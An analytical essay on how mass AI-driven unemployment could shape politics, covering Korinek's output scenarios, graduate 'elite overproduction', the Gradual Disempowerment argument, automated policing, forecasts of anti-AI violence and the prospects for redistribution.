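In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output in 2030 is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is therefore almost unchanged (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and the entire gain goes to the owners of capital. Restoring the lost income of office and professional workers would take about 9% of output, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together. That is about a sixth of the income going to capital, and the rest of the economy would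 still be more than 20% better off.

Compensating displaced workers would take a much larger share of the economic gain if AI replaced people without doing their work much better. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, with a less productive AI and a limited supply of capital, output would be only 7.2% higher, and compensating the same workers would use up 84% of the gain. Whether support is affordable therefore depends on how productive the machines are as well as how many people they displace.

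The effects of displacement also depend on who owns the AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people who expect AI to replace nearly all workers still assume that humans will take part in the economy as consumers and owners of capital. But most families own little capital. A country that rented its AI from foreign companies might have many unemployed people but no AI profits to tax. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that societies could come to depend on a few firms that have little reason to care about the wider public.

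### Surplus graduates

Most of the people displaced in earlier cases were manual workers. The first people AI displaces could be graduates, who are better placed to cause unrest. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical crises, describes the general problem in *End Times* (2023). He calls it "elite overproduction" when more people are qualified for high positions, and expect them, than there are positions to fill. He argues that some of those who miss out turn against the establishment and offer to lead the discontented poor. The idea extends Goldstone's account of divided elites. In Turchin's account the shortage arises because the number of candidates keeps growing, but AI could have the same effect by reducing the number of positions.

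*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* describes how firms might use AI for the work that beginners used to do, leaving a generation "formally educated but excluded from high-value sectors". In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (*Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*), Anastasopoulos argues that AI could draw highly skilled workers into populist politics, which has mostly relied on people who lost manual jobs. Neither source tests its claim.

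Graduates have led political movements before. In 1931, when German graduates faced overcrowded professions, Nazi students won control of the national student union, two years before the party took power. In Spain, politics lecturers founded Podemos, which won seats in parliament. Educated people without good prospects may therefore be more politically effective than the miners and mill workers of earlier cases, but their influence depends on which movements recruit them and whether they can pursue change legally.

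It is also unclear whether graduates would lose their jobs first. Free Systems notes that five states account for about half of American use of Claude but have only 38% of the working-age population, which suggests that AI will hit cities full of office workers hardest. But the essay also cites the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who point out that a job is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer's job includes many tasks, and AI may do some of them badly. A job with few tasks may be easier to automate completely, even if each task is harder for a machine.

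### Workers whom nobody needs

Unemployed people have never been able to strike, but in most of the past cases people with jobs did much of the effective protesting. American strikers in 1934, French public employees in 1995 and Kuwaiti oil workers in 2016 could all stop work that others needed. If machines could replace nearly everyone, even people who still had jobs would lose that power. This would be a bigger break with the past than a rise in unemployment.

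*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's needs, and humans could lose control of these institutions without a sudden seizure of power. Jedlička summarises the political end point as an efficient state run by AI, with no working democratic participation.

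A state that does not tax wages can still be generous, though its rulers may decide the terms, as they do in the Gulf monarchies that share out oil money. Saudi Arabia restored its employees' allowances in 2017 even though few people had protested. Pensioners in democracies cannot strike, but they are usually well protected because they vote. Votes may count for less in an emergency. German cabinets that ruled by decree repeatedly cut unemployment benefits between 1930 and 1932, even though the unemployed could still vote.

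Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society drifting towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their account, changes only reinforce one another, while in history people have also resisted, regulated and refused new technologies. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a prediction, but it does not show that the opposition would win. If workers' power fades as AI improves, they would have the most influence early on, when few had lost anything and most saw little reason to use that influence.

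### Policing by machine

Revolts often succeed because the people ordered to stop them will not or cannot do so. In January 2011 the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against the protesters in Cairo, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned within two weeks. In South Africa in July 2021 there were too few police to stop the riots, and they ran short of ammunition. Automated surveillance and armed machines would carry out orders that soldiers and police might refuse, and a government could deploy far more machines than police officers.

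Granovetter's model of riots shows how such a system could work without making anyone less angry. In his crowd of 100 people, each person joins once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. Police can prevent the riot by identifying and detaining the two people with thresholds of 0 and 1. The other 98 are as ready to join as before, so if the police miss those two on another day, everyone riots.

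Anastasopoulos doubts that such control would be reliable, arguing that predictive systems misclassify people and provoke resistance even in heavily monitored societies. Wrongful arrests could anger people who would otherwise have stayed at home. This is plausible, but nobody has observed a government with highly capable automated policing facing a large jobless population, so neither side has a close precedent.

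If repression worked, the most likely result would be less disorder and more withdrawal. Effective repression would also remove a check on the government. People already in power broke down the constitutional order in Germany in 1933, and partly in Kuwait in 2024. A ruler who did not need the consent of soldiers and police would find this easier.

### Predictions of political violence

Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests, five of whom argued that AI would disrupt jobs faster than institutions could adapt. Only one also claimed that abandoned workers would lose their stake in the system and push society towards revolution or authoritarian control. Some recent articles make a similar claim about violence.

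In the Futurism article *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, Wilkins asks whether the public will "explode into violence". He reasons that workers depend on employment to survive, so mass unemployment would leave millions with nothing to lose. He calls the unemployment itself a major "if". His main academic support is a sentence by the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage stating that AI "generates the structural conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence".

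That sentence comes from Veilleux-Lepage (2026), *Beyond Misuse*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. The article offers a theoretical framework and does not forecast mass unemployment or measure its effects. Veilleux-Lepage says he does not test hypotheses on representative data or predict when or how often violence will occur. He describes three kinds of grievance. The first includes job loss, concentrated wealth and environmental damage from data centres. The second concerns governments, including surveillance and their failure to regulate AI, and the third concerns harm to personal and community life.

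He also raises the strongest objection himself, which is that hundreds of millions of people have the anxieties he describes, but fewer than five alleged attackers have acted on them. He replies that grievance is necessary for this violence but far from sufficient. That claim is much weaker than the one in Futurism's headline, and the history of mass unemployment gives little support to the idea that people without work have nothing to lose. Many of the unemployed in past cases had a pension in the family, benefits, a home or the hope of a payment.

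The two incidents that open his article have no clear link to unemployment. On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Investigators found writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

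Veilleux-Lepage's most original idea is the "accountability gap". When people lose a job or a benefit because of an automated system, it is often hard to name a person who made the decision. In Russia in the 1990s, similar confusion seems to have reduced protest, since people who could say who was to blame for unpaid wages were more likely to take part. Veilleux-Lepage instead expects people to turn on visible targets such as executives, researchers or the local politicians who approved a data centre. Both could happen, with most people confused and inactive while a few attack these targets. AI companies have also made themselves easier to blame by publicly predicting the job losses.

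He thinks speed increases the danger, because retraining schemes, labour laws and benefits take years to change, while AI spreads in months. People then see no legitimate way to get help. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke nearly a thousand knitting frames in three months of 1811. He notes that such violence seems to have receded where regulation and welfare eventually arrived, though historians dispute this.

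*The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), by the risk analysis firm RANE, found only sporadic plots and a few minor attacks at the time, but forecast more as AI disrupted work and politics. The attacks of 2026 fit this prediction. But attacks by a few individuals fall far short of mass unrest, and they can increase even if unemployment does not rise.

### The politics of growth without jobs

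Free Systems predicts a different kind of backlash, in which voters demand punitive policies. In a slump nearly everyone suffers, and Roosevelt could pass the New Deal partly because the rich had lost money too. If AI raised output while destroying jobs, voters would be "furious about being shut out of a booming" economy. The essay compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when workers spent most of a century fighting for reforms.

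It forecasts that a real backlash will begin when unemployment rises by two percentage points and a clear public story blames AI. It describes the two-point figure as arbitrary. The figure is based on estimates that the governing party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so two points could have reversed the 2024 presidential election. Measured from November 2026, the threshold would be an unemployment rate of about 6%. The extreme scenario would easily exceed that rate, but the substantial one would not reach it.

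In May the essay described anger at AI as anxiety with no radical programme behind it, but that description is already out of date. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to the magazine Reason. In November voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, Political Wire reported. Unemployment was lower than a year earlier, so people do not seem to need large job losses to turn against AI, although many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills and water.

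The essay is more convincing about who would react. It cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who found that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. Someone with a secure job may vote differently because their daughter cannot find a first job. This fits the German case, where the slump changed the votes of shopkeepers more than those of the unemployed.

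### Would wealth and votes bring redistribution?

The usual reply to fears of breakdown is that a richer democracy would share the gains, because the many people displaced could vote for it. The AI companies say they want this too. OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots, and Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds and taxes on computing power. Free Systems doubts that such offers will settle the matter, because past settlements came from conflict between organised groups. It expects that voters would see the companies' plans as an opening bid from the people who caused the problem.

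Korinek and colleagues also doubt that growth alone would lead to compensation. They note that compensation "mostly does not happen on its own", citing earlier shocks such as competition from China. Workers' share of American income had already fallen to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The 60% in the model is based on a different measure.

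Voters would also have to agree on the cause of the job losses. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that parties' use of the issue will depend on whom people believe AI helps and harms. Many respondents already thought that AI would replace workers and hurt consumers. Displaced workers who blamed immigrants or the government instead might vote for different policies.

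If AI left 30 percent of adults out of work in a democracy with a growing economy, they would be in a similar position to pensioners in rich countries, provided that they voted together and elections still decided who governed. Those pensioners are numerous, their countries can afford to support them, and their incomes are among the most secure. Residents of the American towns hit by Chinese imports also lived in a rich democracy, but they were a small minority of its voters. South Africa's unemployed are numerous and can vote, and they have won grants that reach more than four in ten residents, but the country can afford only small payments. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have wealth but little voting power, so what they receive depends on their rulers.
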